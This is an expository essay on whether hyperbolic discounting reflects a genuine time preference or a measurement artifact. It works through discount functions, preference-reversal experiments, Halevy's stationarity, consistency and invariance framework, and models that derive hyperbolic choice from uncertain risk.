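# Hyperbolic discounting: genuine preference or measurement artifact

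## Discounting, preference reversals and the two questions they raise

Most people would rather have a good thing now than later, and will accept somewhat less of it to avoid the wait. Economists and psychologists call this discounting and describe it with a discount function, D(t), which is the weight a reward delayed by t receives relative to the same reward now. If D is 0.8 at a delay of one year, 100 units of enjoyment a year away count for as much as 80 today. D(0) is 1 by definition, and the debate is about how D falls as the delay grows.

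Under exponential discounting, the value of a reward falls at a constant rate as it is delayed, so each further week takes off the same percentage. Under hyperbolic discounting, the rate falls with delay, so the first week lowers the value by a large percentage and the fiftieth by very little. Experiments since the early 1980s appear to show that people discount hyperbolically, and economists have used this to explain undersaving, procrastination and addiction. Other researchers think that much of the evidence reflects something other than a preference about time.

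Suppose a person considers two pairs of offers on the same day. She prefers $100 now to $110 in a week, but she prefers $110 in eleven weeks to $100 in ten. Both choices offer $10 for waiting one more week, and she accepts only when that week starts in ten weeks. This is a static reversal, because she states both preferences at once and no one has yet observed what she chooses when the ten weeks have passed. Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002) point out in *Time Discounting and Time Preference* that the classic demonstrations, with humans and with pigeons, were all of this kind, and that researchers mostly assumed the person would also change her mind as the date arrived.

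### Three discount functions

Exponential discounting comes from the economist Paul Samuelson. In 1937 he proposed that a person choosing among plans of consumption acts so as to maximise

U = u(c₀) + δ·u(c₁) + δ²·u(c₂) + …

where u(c) is the enjoyment that consumption c brings in its period and δ, usually a little below 1, is the weight on a delay of one period. The discount function is therefore D(t) = δ^t. Samuelson claimed little for it. His article ran to five pages, and Fiévet (2022), in *Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility*, argues that he was mainly after a way to measure utility, with choice over time coming in along the way. He called it "completely arbitrary" to assume that people maximise such a sum, and he disowned any connection with welfare. Economists adopted the model as a description of behaviour and as a standard for policy anyway. Frederick and colleagues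 put this down to its simplicity and its likeness to the compound interest formula, since no experiment had shown it to be true.

If dollars directly measure enjoyment, the person in the example compares 100 with 110δ for the near pair and 100δ^10 with 110δ^11 for the distant pair. Dividing the distant comparison by δ^10 gives the near one, so anyone who takes $100 now must also take $100 in ten weeks, whatever δ is. No exponential function can therefore produce the reversal. Even the near choice is strange by itself, because it requires δ below 100/110, or about 0.909 a week, which compounds to 0.007 over a year. A person who discounted at that rate would sell a claim to $10,000 next year for about $70 today.

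Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, considered someone who chooses the consumption plan that looks best today and can reconsider it later, having learned nothing new. If the weight she gives a date depends on how far away it is, she will stick to the plan only if she discounts at a constant rate. Strotz saw no reason why people should discount this way. He supposed that most of us start out overvaluing near satisfactions relative to distant ones, and he drew a curve of that shape but gave no formula for it.

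The formulas came from work on animals. Frederick and colleagues trace D(t) = 1/t to the psychiatrist George Ainslie in 1975, while Laibson (1997), in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting*, credits an earlier study by Shin-Ho Chung and Richard Herrnstein. That function becomes infinite at a delay of zero, which is awkward for a weight on what happens now. In the 1980s Herrnstein and James Mazur used

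D(t) = 1/(1 + kt)

instead, and this is the form that psychologists usually mean by hyperbolic discounting. The constant k sets how steeply the curve starts. At delay t the curve is falling at the rate k/(1 + kt), so with k = 0.2 and t in weeks the rate is 20 percent a week at the outset and under 7 percent ten weeks out.

The same k produces the reversal. The $110 in a week is worth 110/1.2, or 91.7, which is less than 100, so she prefers the $100. At the longer delays the $100 is worth 100/3, or 33.3, and the $110 is worth 110/3.2, or 34.4, so she slightly prefers the $110. Her preference switches when the earlier offer is five weeks away and both are worth 50. Any k above 0.1 gives the same two choices.

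Pigeons also reverse their preferences in this way. *Preference reversal and delayed reinforcement* (Ainslie and Herrnstein, 1981) reports an experiment on six pigeons kept at 80 percent of their normal feeding weight, which Frederick and colleagues list among the demonstrations of reversal. Miscalculated compound interest, one of the rival explanations, cannot account for reversals in pigeons, but the birds may still treat delayed food as uncertain.

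Laibson wanted a function with the hyperbola's main property that would still let him solve problems about saving. He took one from Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak, who in 1968 had used it for how a generation weighs its descendants' welfare against its own:

D(0) = 1, and D(t) = βδ^t for every later period, with β below 1.

Here β reduces the value of everything that is not immediate by the same proportion, and δ then discounts at a constant rate. Laibson called this quasi-hyperbolic. Economists call the extra weight that β gives the present "present bias". With β = 0.9 and δ anywhere from 0.91 to 1, the $110 in a week is worth at most $99, so the person takes the immediate $100. For the distant pair, β multiplies both sums and so doesn't affect the choice. With δ = 1, she compares $90 with $99 and waits for the larger sum.

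The table gives the present value, in dollars, of each offer under the three functions, together with the value of $100 a year away.

| Discount function (t in weeks) | $100 now | $110 in 1 week | $100 in 10 weeks | $110 in 11 weeks | $100 in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, δ = 0.9 | 100 | 99.0 | 34.9 | 34.5 | 0.4 |
| Exponential, δ = 0.95 | 100 | 104.5 | 59.9 | 62.6 | 6.9 |
| Hyperbolic, k = 0.2 | 100 | 91.7 | 33.3 | 34.4 | 8.8 |
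| Quasi-hyperbolic, β = 0.9, δ = 0.999 | 100 | 98.9 | 89.1 | 97.9 | 85.4 |

The hyperbolic and quasi-hyperbolic rows give the same two choices but differ in almost everything else. A person with the hyperbolic function would accept $9 today in place of $100 next year, while a person with the quasi-hyperbolic function would require about $85. So the reversal counts against the exponential function, given the assumptions about money made above, but it doesn't show which function should replace it, or whether any discount function is responsible for the reversal.

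### How researchers elicit time preference

Economists commonly use a choice list to learn more than a single pair of choices can show. *Time Preference* (Cheung, 2024) describes the standard design. The experimenter fixes two dates and one of the amounts, then varies the other amount line by line: $100 today or $100 in a week, $100 today or $102 in a week, and so on upward. Nearly everyone takes the earlier money on the first line. The line at which a participant switches to the later money shows, to within one step, how much she demands for the wait. Usually the experimenter then draws one line at random and pays the option the participant chose on it, which gives her a reason to answer every line truthfully.

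A second list, with both dates moved ten weeks later, tests whether the discount rate falls with delay. A person with k = 0.2 would switch at $120 on the list that starts today and at about $107 on the later one. A person with β = 0.9 and δ = 0.999 would switch just above $111 on the first list and just above $100 on the second. Two lists can distinguish functions that the original pair of choices could not.

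An older and quicker method is to ask people directly how much money later would be worth the same to them as a given sum now. When the economist Richard Thaler did this in 1981 with hypothetical questions, the median answers treated $15 now as equal to $20 in a month, $50 in a year or $100 in ten years. Frederick and colleagues convert these into average annual discount rates of 345, 120 and 19 percent. The case for hyperbolic discounting first rested on evidence of this sort.

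Lists and matching share a weakness, which Cheung illustrates with apples. Someone who prefers one apple today to two tomorrow may dislike waiting, or she may get little out of a second apple. An analyst who assumes that two apples are twice as good as one will overstate her impatience. James Andreoni and Charles Sprenger's answer, published in 2012, was the convex time budget, in which the person divides a sum between two dates at a given interest rate. Suppose she has 100 tokens, each worth $1 now or $1.10 in a week. She might take $60 now and put the other 40 tokens into $44 next week. If every dollar were worth the same to her, she would have no reason to split: she would put all the tokens on whichever date came out ahead after discounting. If further dollars on the same date matter less and less, she spreads the money until

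u′(x) = 1.10 · D · u′(y)

where x and y are the sums at the earlier and later dates, u′ is the enjoyment from one more dollar, and D is the weight of the later date relative to the earlier. By changing the interest rate, the experimenter learns how fast u′ falls. By moving both dates together, the experimenter learns whether D is different when the earlier date is today.

How much the correction matters is unsettled. Cheung reports that researchers who infer the shape of u from choices between gambles find strong curvature and therefore estimate much lower discount rates. Those who infer it from choices over time, including Andreoni and Sprenger, find that u is nearly linear, so the correction barely changes their estimated rates. But curvature alone cannot make the exponential function fit the running example, because δ^10 still cancels when u(100) and u(110) replace 100 and 110.

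All these methods usually involve offering people money. *Measuring Time Preferences* (Cohen, Ericson and colleagues, 2016) found 222 empirical papers on the subject, more than 60 percent of which gave people a choice between money earlier and money later. But the discount function in the models applies to enjoyment, and people don't have to spend a payment on the day they receive it.

### Cause and standing

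The two choices an experimenter records have several possible causes. The person may have a taste for the present, as the β in Laibson's function implies. She may also doubt that the experimenter will pay next week, be short of cash until Friday, or have misjudged what 10 percent a week amounts to. If the data are averages, the analyst may have pooled people who each discount at a constant rate of their own, producing a curve that describes none of them. Frederick and colleagues therefore distinguish "time discounting", which covers any reason to care less about a later consequence, including uncertainty, from "time preference", which is only the preference for enjoyment now over enjoyment later. Experiments measure time discounting, but researchers often report the results as time preference.

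A separate question is whether somebody who wants to act in this person's interest should respect the choice or correct it. The terms "artifact" and "bias" belong to different questions. An artifact is a pattern that the analyst reads as a time preference although something else produced it, while a bias is a disposition that deserves correction. A real taste for the present can still be a bias if the person regrets it and would pay to be rid of it. If she took the $100 because she doubted next week's payment, the apparent present bias is an artifact, but the doubt may be well founded, in which case her choice was sensible and there is nothing to correct. An arithmetical slip is also an artifact, but she would presumably want it pointed out.

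A value learner is an AI system that infers what a person wants from her choices or statements and acts on the inference. It has to answer both questions before it can use the two choices. If it mistakes a reasonable doubt that the money will come for impatience, it will push her to wait for money that may never come. If it mistakes an impulse she regrets for a settled value, it will help her do what she wishes she would stop doing.

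Knowing what causes a pattern of choice does not always settle whether it is a mistake. Frederick and colleagues doubt that the departures from Samuelson's model are mistakes, because people generally stand by their choices over time when shown them, whereas they often recognize a logical fallacy once it is explained. In one of their examples, people preferred a rising salary to a falling one with the same total, even after researchers explained that the falling one would allow more consumption every year. But that example concerns sequences of wages, and the others in that discussion concern dinners and the size or sign of the sums, so none involves a reversal between a near reward and a distant one. Some of the evidence on near rewards points the other way. Frederick and colleagues also describe a study by Dan Ariely and Klaus Wertenbroch in which executive students at MIT set their own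 deadlines for three papers. Many chose early dates, even though late papers lost marks and they could have made all three due at the end of term. Those students apparently wanted to guard against their own later preferences.

Strotz had already seen that when a person's preferences really change, it is not obvious which preferences should decide. He compared the person over time to a family of brothers in which the eldest controls the estate and each year the eldest dies. Each head of the family may divide the money differently, and no neutral point of view settles which division the family wants. He found nothing "patently irrational" in such inner conflict, as long as the person takes it into account. Still, as a practical rule, he suggested trusting people's decisions about how to allocate between future dates, provided none of the dates is close, and worrying about decisions that bring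 immediate satisfaction but have bad consequences later.

In the example, the rule favours the $110. That is reasonable if the two choices differ only in how soon the money comes. But if she took the $100 because she doubted the experimenter would pay later, the rule gives the wrong answer. Both distant sums depend on the experimenter's promise, so she may as well pick the larger. Today the $100 is cash in hand, and she wasn't deciding whether to give that up when she chose between the distant sums.

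## Three properties that reversal tests confuse

Suppose the experimenter in the running example comes back after ten weeks and again offers the person $100 on the spot or $110 in a week. Together with the two choices she made on the first day, that makes three:

- the near choice, made today, between $100 now and $110 in a week;
- the distant choice, also made today, between $100 in ten weeks and $110 in eleven;
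- the return choice, made in week ten, between $100 at that moment and $110 in week eleven.

Comparing the near choice with the distant one tests stationarity, because both are made on the same day and only the payment dates differ. Comparing the distant choice with the return choice tests time consistency, because both concern the same money on the same calendar dates. Comparing the near choice with the return choice tests time invariance, because both offer the same amounts after the same delays but are made ten weeks apart.

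### Any two properties imply the third

In *Time Consistency* (2015), the economist Yoram Halevy worked out how the properties are related. In a slightly simplified version of his notation, (x, t) is a payment of x dollars on date t, and ∼ₜ means that the person, judging on date t, is indifferent between two payments. In the three statements below, x and y are any amounts, a and b are any delays, t is today's date, and s is a later date.

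Near: (x, t + a) ∼ₜ (y, t + b)

Distant: (x, s + a) ∼ₜ (y, s + b)

Return: (x, s + a) ∼ₛ (y, s + b)

Her preferences are stationary if Near and Distant are always both true or both false, whatever the amounts, delays and dates. They are time invariant if the same holds for Near and Return, and time consistent if it holds for Distant and Return.

Halevy's proposition is that any two of these properties imply the third. Suppose she is stationary and time invariant. By stationarity, Distant is true exactly when Near is, and by time invariance, Near is true exactly when Return is. So Distant is true exactly when Return is, which is time consistency. Similarly, stationarity and time consistency connect Near to Return through Distant, and time invariance and time consistency connect Near to Distant through Return. Proving this for indifference is enough because she prefers more money to less: if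 $108 in a week is worth exactly $100 now to her, she will take $110 in a week over $100 now.

It follows that nobody can violate exactly one of the properties. In the running example, she takes the $100 in the near choice and the $110 in the distant one, so she is not stationary and must also violate one of the other two. If she takes the $100 again in week ten, she is time invariant but has gone back on her plan, so she is time inconsistent. If she waits for the $110, she is time consistent but not time invariant, because she now accepts a wait that she refused ten weeks earlier. Her two choices on the first day don't show which she will do, so a researcher who infers time inconsistency from them has to assume time invariance.

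That assumption can fail for ordinary reasons. Read, Frederick and Airoldi (2012), in *Four days later in Cincinnati*, imagine a teenager whose girlfriend has a birthday in three weeks. He prefers $100 now to $110 in four weeks because he needs the money for a present, but he prefers $110 in 30 weeks to $100 in 26 because both dates fall after the birthday. He will still prefer to wait when week 26 comes, so his choices show a textbook static reversal even though his preference doesn't change over time.

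The blog post *Time consistency and stationarity* describes a case in which even the person's tastes stay the same. She likes an occasional glass of wine but not one every day. She had none yesterday, so she would like one today. She knows that she will drink wine in nine days, so she would rather have none on the tenth, and when the tenth day arrives she still wants none. Her preference about the tenth day has not changed, but she answers "wine today or no wine today?" differently on that day than she did on the first. The post concludes that Halevy's definitions tacitly assume that the value of a reward is independent of what comes before and after it, which Halevy denies. The proof does not need this assumption, since it only connects three statements. But the wine case does show that unchanged tastes are a weaker condition than time invariance, so a researcher who is sure that tastes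 have not changed still cannot assume time invariance.

The opposite mistake is also possible. Someone who discounts at a constant 5 percent a week chooses the $110 over the $100 in both the near and the distant choice. But if her rent is due in week ten and she is short of cash, she may take the $100 when that week comes. Her choices on the first day were stationary, but she was time inconsistent, and a researcher who asked her only on that day would miss the inconsistency.

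### Three switching points per student

Halevy observed all three properties in the same people by running his experiment in weekly economics tutorials at the University of British Columbia. Students had to attend anyway, so collecting a later payment required no extra trip, and they had good reason to expect the experimenters to come back. In week 0, each student filled in a near list, with twelve choices between $100 now and some amount from $99 to $110 a week later, and a distant list with the same amounts four and five weeks away. In week 4, when the distant list's earlier payment had become immediate, students completed that list again without seeing their previous answers. Halevy then compared the amounts at which each student switched to the later payment in the three sets of answers. He also used parallel lists with $10 in place of $100, and paid most students from those and a few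 in each class from the $100 lists.

In the main experiment, a coin toss decided whether the distant or the return answers counted for payment, so a cautious student might have answered alike on both to hedge. Halevy therefore added a robustness treatment with other students and did not tell them in advance that they would choose again. They returned in week 5, and he based their payment for that part only on their later answers. After he excluded students who missed the second part and a few with unusable answers, 117 remained in the main experiment and 59 in the robustness treatment.

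Three switching points can agree or disagree in five ways. *Weighted Temporal Utility* (Gerber and Rohde, 2013) gives a different utility function to produce each pattern, and the last column of the table describes these functions in words. The counts come from the $100 lists.

| Switching points | Properties satisfied | Main (117) | Robustness (59) | Utility that produces the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
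| all equal | all three | 41 | 22 | constant discount rate, fixed utility of money |
| near = return, distant differs | time invariance only | 12 | 6 | falling discount rate, fixed utility of money |
| near = distant, return differs | stationarity only | 25 | 12 | constant rate, utility changes with the date of choosing |
| distant = return, near differs | time consistency only | 15 | 3 | constant rate, utility depends on the date of payment |
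| all differ | none | 24 | 16 | falling rate, utility changes with the date of choosing |

The utility of a payment can reasonably depend on its date. Someone who expects to be richer in ten weeks will get less out of an extra $100 then than now. Gerber and Rohde write the value of a sum x at time t as D(t)·[u(bₜ + x) − u(bₜ)], where bₜ is what she expects to consume at t without the payment. If her forecast is right, she has no reason to change her plan later, even if shifting both payments by the same amount of time changes which one she prefers.

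About half the students were time consistent (56 of 117 in the main experiment and 25 of 59 in the robustness treatment). If switching points one line apart count as the same, these shares rise to 60 and 56 percent. The hyperbolic and quasi-hyperbolic models belong in the second row, but most students in that row were more patient about the near payments than about the distant ones. Only 3 of the 117 students and 5 of the 59 had the textbook pattern of time-invariant static present bias.

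A researcher who used only the near and distant lists would have misjudged whether some students were time consistent. The lists show static present bias in 22 of the 117 students, but 8 of those 22 made the same choices in week 4 that they had made in advance. Of the 61 students who were time inconsistent, 25 had been perfectly stationary. Among those 61, 37 shifted towards the immediate money and 24 shifted away from it, a difference that Halevy could not distinguish statistically from an even split.

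The count of 3 students out of 117 probably understates how many have any preference for the present. A hyperbolic discounter whose finances also changed between the two visits would be counted in the last row, among the 24 for whom no property held. Random errors in filling in the lists would also move people out of the second row, although the count stays at 3 when a difference of one line is ignored. Cash shortage may also account for part of the third row. Twenty-five students took the immediate $100 on every line of at least one list, and only 4 of them were time invariant.

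A smaller trial that Halevy ran in 2009, with $10 payments, showed the same variety. Halevy reports in the supplement that 15 of the 58 students were stationary but changed their minds later, while 9 were time invariant but not stationary. In the first wave, 4 of 28 students were non-stationary and time consistent, compared with none of 30 in the second. Halevy attributed this to students learning to trust the experimenters. A student who doubts the promise of payment at first, but believes it once the experimenters have come back, can look impatient about near payments without revising a plan.

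### Asking the same people again

Testing time consistency alone is simpler because it needs only the distant and return choices. Hyperbolic discounting predicts that people will change their minds, mostly by switching towards the smaller, sooner reward as it comes close. In two experiments by email, Read and colleagues counted switches in each direction.

In the first study, 128 people from British universities and an online pool answered questions on four successive Tuesdays. Each week they chose between a smaller, sooner sum and a larger, later one, such as £20 within a day or £21 in a week, and £23 in five weeks or £24 in six. They were asked about the later pairs again as the dates approached. In the first week, 47 percent took the earlier money when it was almost immediate, compared with 38 or 39 percent when it was one to five weeks away. This is the usual static pattern, in a mild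 form. But when the researchers compared each person's earliest choice about a pair with the choice made on the day, they found 44 switches towards the sooner money and 42 towards the later. The group therefore showed declining impatience across dates but no tendency to abandon patient plans.

The second experiment delivered the immediate reward faster. Read and colleagues offered 201 Americans an Amazon gift certificate for $20 in three weeks or $21 in five. Three weeks later, they unexpectedly let everyone choose again, and anyone who wanted the $20 would have it within an hour. Nineteen people switched to the sooner certificate and 20 to the later one. Pooling both experiments, the researchers estimated with 95 percent probability that between 43 and 58 percent of switches were to the sooner reward. This rules out a strong shift towards the present for these rewards, though people don't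 consume a gift certificate directly.

Earlier experiments of the same kind had produced conflicting results. Ainslie and Varda Haendel offered patients in a substance abuse programme a choice between money on Friday and 25 percent more on Monday, and found 26 impatient switches and 4 patient ones. The patients could revise their choice on Friday, so some may have given their first answer little thought. Serdar Sayman and Ayse Öncüler found 29 impatient switches and 66 patient ones among MBA students. Read and colleagues guess that talk among participants pushed the patients towards spending money for the weekend and the MBA students towards the higher return, but neither experiment can confirm this.

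When Read and colleagues asked people why they had switched, many mentioned something that had happened in between. One had given notice at her job and felt short of money. Another had realised that her husband's birthday was coming up. These people had learned something about what they needed, and did not describe a pull from the present as such.

*Be patient when measuring hyperbolic discounting* (Janssens, Kramer and Swart, 2017) reports all three comparisons for 240 participants in rural Nigeria, where incomes fluctuate and credit is scarce. The participants divided vouchers between tomorrow and a month from now, and between two and three months from now. Two months later, they again divided vouchers between tomorrow and a month away. Time consistency was violated by 43.4 percent, but only 24.2 percent of all participants also violated stationarity, as a hyperbolic discounter should.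 For nearly half of those who violated both, one reversal was towards the present and the other towards the future, which no hyperbolic function allows. Roughly one participant in eight made both reversals in the same direction. The participants who were stationary but time inconsistent had less access to informal credit than the others and had lost more wealth over time, so the researchers think that cash shortage caused part of the inconsistency.

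Janssens and colleagues have to assume that tomorrow still feels like the present, because their earliest payment was always a day away. If it does not, their experiment could not have detected the quasi-hyperbolic β, and the small overlap between the violations is weaker evidence against present bias. Their wider finding, that people's answers to the same question change within months, does not depend on this assumption, but its cause is less clear. Wiegand, in *Remote Experiments in Trust and Time*, also measured the same people repeatedly and found systematic variation within individuals, whereas Stephan Meier and Charles Sprenger, in a field experiment with low-income American taxpayers, could explain the changes they saw as random noise.

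### When news explains a change of plan

A time-consistent person may change her plan if she learns something between the advance choice and the later one. In *Dynamic Preference "Reversals" and Time Inconsistency* (2026; working paper 2021), Philipp Strack and Dmitry Taubinsky ask what data could rule out this explanation. They consider a person who maximises expected utility, correctly forecasts how likely each future state is, and learns only later which state has occurred. The state can be anything that affects what she wants, such as hunger or a busy week.

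With two options, a researcher can reject time consistency only if a person prefers one option in advance and then chooses the other in every state. If she sometimes keeps to her plan, some assignment of utilities to states will make both her plan and her revisions optimal. The same condition applies to many options along a single line, such as how much of a task to do today. The researcher must know her full advance ranking, and her preferences in each later state must be single-peaked, meaning that she has a favourite amount and likes other amounts less the farther they are from it on either side. If she plans to do half the work on the earlier day, the researcher can reject time consistency only if she always chooses to do more than half when the day comes, or always less. Strack and Taubinsky knew of no study with such a result.

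A study of snacks shows that a lopsided pattern of revisions can prove little. Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen asked office workers a week ahead whether they wanted fruit or junk food, then let them choose again when the snack arrived. About half chose fruit in advance, but only about a fifth did on the day. Of those who switched, 70 went to junk food and 5 to fruit.

Strack and Taubinsky construct a time-consistent population that does nearly the same. On 80 percent of days, each person prefers the unhealthy snack by 1 unit of utility. On the other 20 percent, she has overeaten and prefers the healthy one by 5. Someone who cannot foresee which kind of day it will be does best to order the healthy snack, since 0.2 × 5 is more than 0.8 × 1. If 38 percent of people cannot foresee it and the rest can, then 0.38 + 0.62 × 0.2, or 50 percent, order the healthy snack in advance, but only 20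 percent want it on the day. The 30 percent who change their minds all switch to the unhealthy snack.

The same numbers fit the money example. If the $100 in week ten turns out to be worth 1 unit more to her than the $110 in week eleven in four cases out of five, and a bill makes the $110 worth 5 units more in the fifth, she will plan to wait but usually take the $100. She will then look present-biased even though she isn't. An analyst can tell from her choices which option she preferred, but not by how much, and so can suppose that her reasons for waiting are rare but strong.

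The explanation from rare cravings is possible but not necessarily likely. Present bias is a simpler explanation of the snack choices because it predicts the direction of the switches, whereas the analyst had to choose rare cravings to fit them. But the same argument applies to results that seem to show no present bias. If people's reasons for taking money early are rare and strong, time-consistent people will switch mostly towards patience, and a moderate present bias could make switches in both directions equally common. Participants in the email experiments might therefore have some present bias despite the even split.

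Putting a number on β is harder still. Strack and Taubinsky take someone who must divide one unit of work between two days. In advance she plans to do half on each. When the first day arrives she does 45 percent of it on average, with a standard deviation of 12 points. Let x be the share she does on the first day and x^γ the effort it costs her, and let θ₁ and θ₂ stand for how hard work turns out to be on each day. On the first day she then chooses x so that

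(γ − 1)·log(x/(1 − x)) = log(E[θ₂]/E[θ₁]) + log β

where E is her expectation on that day. With γ = 2, and θ₁ and θ₂ varying independently in the same way, the θ term averages to zero and β comes out at about 0.45/0.55, or 0.82. Researchers have usually estimated β on that assumption.

Other assumptions fit the same data equally well. A few days are very hard, so a typical day is easier than the average. If she learns only about the second day, its work usually turns out easier than she expected, so she has a good reason to postpone and β rises to 0.93. If she learns only about the first day, that day's work usually turns out easier, so she should do more of it at once. She does less, so β must be as low as 0.72. With γ = 3 the two estimates are 1.11 and 0.41, and the first implies that she gives the future extra weight. Strack and Taubinsky calculate β under seven assumptions about news,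 each with two values of γ, and get results from 0.15 to 8.17.

The evidence suggests that such shocks are not small in practice. If revisions came from a stable β, the people who revised most on one occasion should also do so on the next. In a study of food choice by Sally Sadoff, Anya Samek and Charles Sprenger, the correlation between two occasions was only 0.2 to 0.33, so stable differences between people explain 4 to 11 percent of the variation in revisions. Some of the rest may come from careless answers rather than news, but those aren't evidence of time preference either.

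### Asking how much, not only which

Researchers can avoid this problem by measuring how strongly people prefer an option. Suppose someone would pay $1 in advance to get the healthy snack instead of the unhealthy one. On the day, she would pay $1 for the unhealthy snack in 80 percent of cases and $5 for the healthy one in 20 percent. Her average valuation of the healthy snack on the day is therefore 0.2 × 5 − 0.8 × 1, or $0.20. A time-consistent person's valuation may vary from day to day, but if she forecasts correctly, the average must equal what she would pay in advance. New information therefore cannot explain why this person's valuation falls from $1 in advance to an average of $0.20 on the day.

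The comparison is valid only if money measures value the same way in both cases. She must pay on the same later date each time, so that she discounts the payment equally, and a dollar must be worth as much to her when she is hungry as when she is full. For small sums, the researcher can also treat the value of money as proportional to the amount. Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin came close to these conditions by asking people how much money, paid later, they would want for doing a task. If someone wants $9 when asked in advance and $10 on average when the work is about to start, β is 0.9.

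Such a yardstick is harder to find for a choice between $100 and $110, because news that leaves her short of cash in week ten can also change what money is worth to her in week eleven. Strack and Taubinsky recommend measuring against something so far off that nothing she learns in the meantime will affect its value to her. An experimenter could ask how much of a payment due next year she would give up to get the $100 in week ten instead of the $110 in week eleven, then ask her again in week ten.

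## Unknown risk as a source of hyperbolic choice

Anyone who thinks a promised reward may never arrive has a reason to discount it, even if she doesn't mind waiting. *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting* (Dasgupta and Maskin, 2005) gives the example of a blackbird waiting for raspberries to ripen. A flock of crows may eat them all at any moment, so the bird should value ripe berries tomorrow less than ripe berries now.

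Suppose the bird faces a constant, known hazard rate λ, the chance per unit of time that the reward disappears before it arrives. The chance that the berries are still there after a time t is e^(−λt). As Said (2018) explains in *Hyperbolic discounting*, a reward with a 60 percent chance of surviving is worth 60 percent of its immediate value, so this survival function is also a discount function. Because it is exponential, with δ = e^(−λ), it cannot produce the reversal in the running example.

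### Deriving the hyperbola

Sozou (1998), in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, considered someone who faces a constant hazard but does not know how high it is. Let her beliefs about λ follow an exponential distribution with mean k:

f(λ) = (1/k)·e^(−λ/k)

She thinks low hazards more likely than high ones but rules out none. For each possible λ, the reward survives to time t with probability e^(−λt). To find her overall expectation of survival, S(t), she weights each of these probabilities by f(λ) and adds them up:

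S(t) = ∫₀^∞ (1/k)·e^(−λ/k)·e^(−λt) dλ = (1/k)·∫₀^∞ e^(−λ(1/k + t)) dλ

The integral of e^(−cλ) from zero to infinity is 1/c. Here c is 1/k + t, so

S(t) = (1/k)·1/(1/k + t) = 1/(1 + kt)

This is the same hyperbola that Herrnstein and Mazur fitted to animals' choices, with the constant k equal to the average hazard she expects. She has no preference for the present, and every hazard in the model is constant over time.

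A cruder example shows why the discount rate falls with delay. Suppose half of experimenters always pay, while the promises of the other half fail at a rate of 50 percent a week. In the first week, 25 percent of all promises fail. Two thirds of the remaining promises come from reliable experimenters, so only 17 percent of them fail in the second week, although no experimenter has become more reliable. In general, the discount rate at delay t is the average hazard among promises that have lasted that long, and it falls as long as the subject is unsure which hazard she faces. Only the exact hyperbolic shape depends on the hazard rates being exponentially distributed.

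### What she learns in ten weeks

If k is 0.2 per week, the person in the running example shows the familiar pattern on the first day, choosing the $100 now but the $110 in the distant pair.

Ten weeks later the experimenter comes back with both offers intact, which is evidence that the hazard is low. By Bayes' rule, her new beliefs about λ are proportional to the old ones times the chance of surviving s weeks, which is e^(−λ/k)·e^(−λs). This is again an exponential distribution, with mean k/(1 + ks). After ten weeks the mean is 0.2/(1 + 2), or 0.067, and the $110 in a week is worth 110/1.067, or 103.1, so she keeps to her plan and waits.

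Sozou's account thus predicts static reversals without dynamic ones. The person choosing is time consistent, but her preferences are neither stationary nor time invariant, like those of 8 of the 22 students with static present bias in Halevy's tutorials. The account also predicts that she would take the $100 if a stranger made her the same offer in week ten, because she has learned nothing about the stranger.

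This prediction does not depend on the exponential distribution. At any time t before week ten, the two sums are worth 100·S(10)/S(t) and 110·S(11)/S(t), and S(t) cancels when she compares them. A known hazard that falls with time would give the same result, as would an added preference for the present that discounts at a constant rate. Halevy (2005) proves more generally, in *Diminishing Impatience*, that someone who updates by Bayes' rule is time consistent if and only if her time preference apart from risk is exponential, regardless of how the hazard changes over time.

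In 1999, Azfar extended Sozou's model by giving the person an ordinary exponential discount rate as well as an unknown hazard. According to Halevy, Azfar also noted that a constant but unknown *discount* rate leads to inconsistent choices. Averaging over possible discount rates produces the same kind of falling curve, but ten weeks without a loss give her evidence only about the hazard, not about how patient she is.

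Dasgupta and Maskin think Sozou's model predicts the opposite of a dynamic reversal. They argue that someone who plans to wait for the $110 rather than take the $100 should become more resolved as the date approaches, because her estimate of the hazard has dropped. This seems to be a mistake. Her plan mattered only if the offers survived to week ten, so she had already used the lower estimate when she made it. The $110 is worth 3.1 percent more than the $100 both on the first day and in week ten. Dasgupta and Maskin are right, though, that the model cannot explain why people abandon their plans.

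Saito (2015), in *A Relationship between Risk and Time Preferences*, assumes that a reward today is certain and that the chance of getting a later one falls steadily towards zero with delay. The paper shows that anyone who maximises expected utility will then rank two dated rewards the same way whenever she is asked. Biologists and psychologists who had tried to explain dynamic reversals by a changing hazard could not have succeeded without dropping either expected utility or one of these assumptions about risk. Halevy (2008) dropped expected utility by modelling a person who gives certainty extra weight, while Dasgupta and Maskin kept it and changed the kind of risk.

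### Rewards that may come early

In Dasgupta and Maskin's model, the blackbird knows how often crows come but not exactly when the berries will ripen. They are most likely to ripen at time T, but they may do so sooner, with the same small probability q in each unit of time before T. If V is the food value of the berries, the prospect is worth

V·[∫₀^T q·e^(−λt) dt + (1 − qT)·e^(−λT)]

The integral covers early ripening, and the last term covers ripening on time. A blackberry bush some distance away will yield more food but probably ripen later, and the bird can watch only one bush.

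The same formula applies to the money. Suppose λ is known to be 12 percent a week and, as judged on the first day, each sum has a 5 percent chance of arriving in any given week before it is due. On the first day, the $100 due in ten weeks is worth $44.2 and the $110 due in eleven is worth $46.8, so she plans to wait for the $110. If neither has arrived early by week ten, the $110 is worth only $98.2, and she takes the $100. Her preference switches about twelve days before the $100 is due. Without the chance of early arrival, she would prefer the $100 no matter how far off the payments were.

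She switches because time affects the two sums differently. Each week brings both due dates closer, which raises both values in the same proportion. But each week without a payment also reduces the chance of an early one, and this lowers the value of the $110 more than that of the $100. So when the two are equal in value, the $110 is falling relative to the $100. The chance that the $110 will arrive early has dropped from 55 percent on the first day to 10 percent in week ten.

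This change of mind leaves her better off, and on the first day she would not pay to prevent it. She preferred the $110 partly because it might come early, and she has since learned that it didn't. The result depends on how the chances of early payment are spread. If only the $100 could come early during some period, its failure to arrive then would count against the $100 instead.

| | Sozou | Azfar | Dasgupta and Maskin |
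|---|---|---|---|
| What she is unsure of | how high the hazard is | how high the hazard is | when the reward will arrive |
| Hazard rate | constant, unknown | constant, unknown | constant, known |
| Time preference apart from risk | none | constant rate | none |
| What she learns by waiting | the hazard is probably low | the hazard is probably low | an early payment is less likely |
| Static reversal | yes | yes | yes, with the numbers above |
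| Dynamic reversal | no | no | yes |

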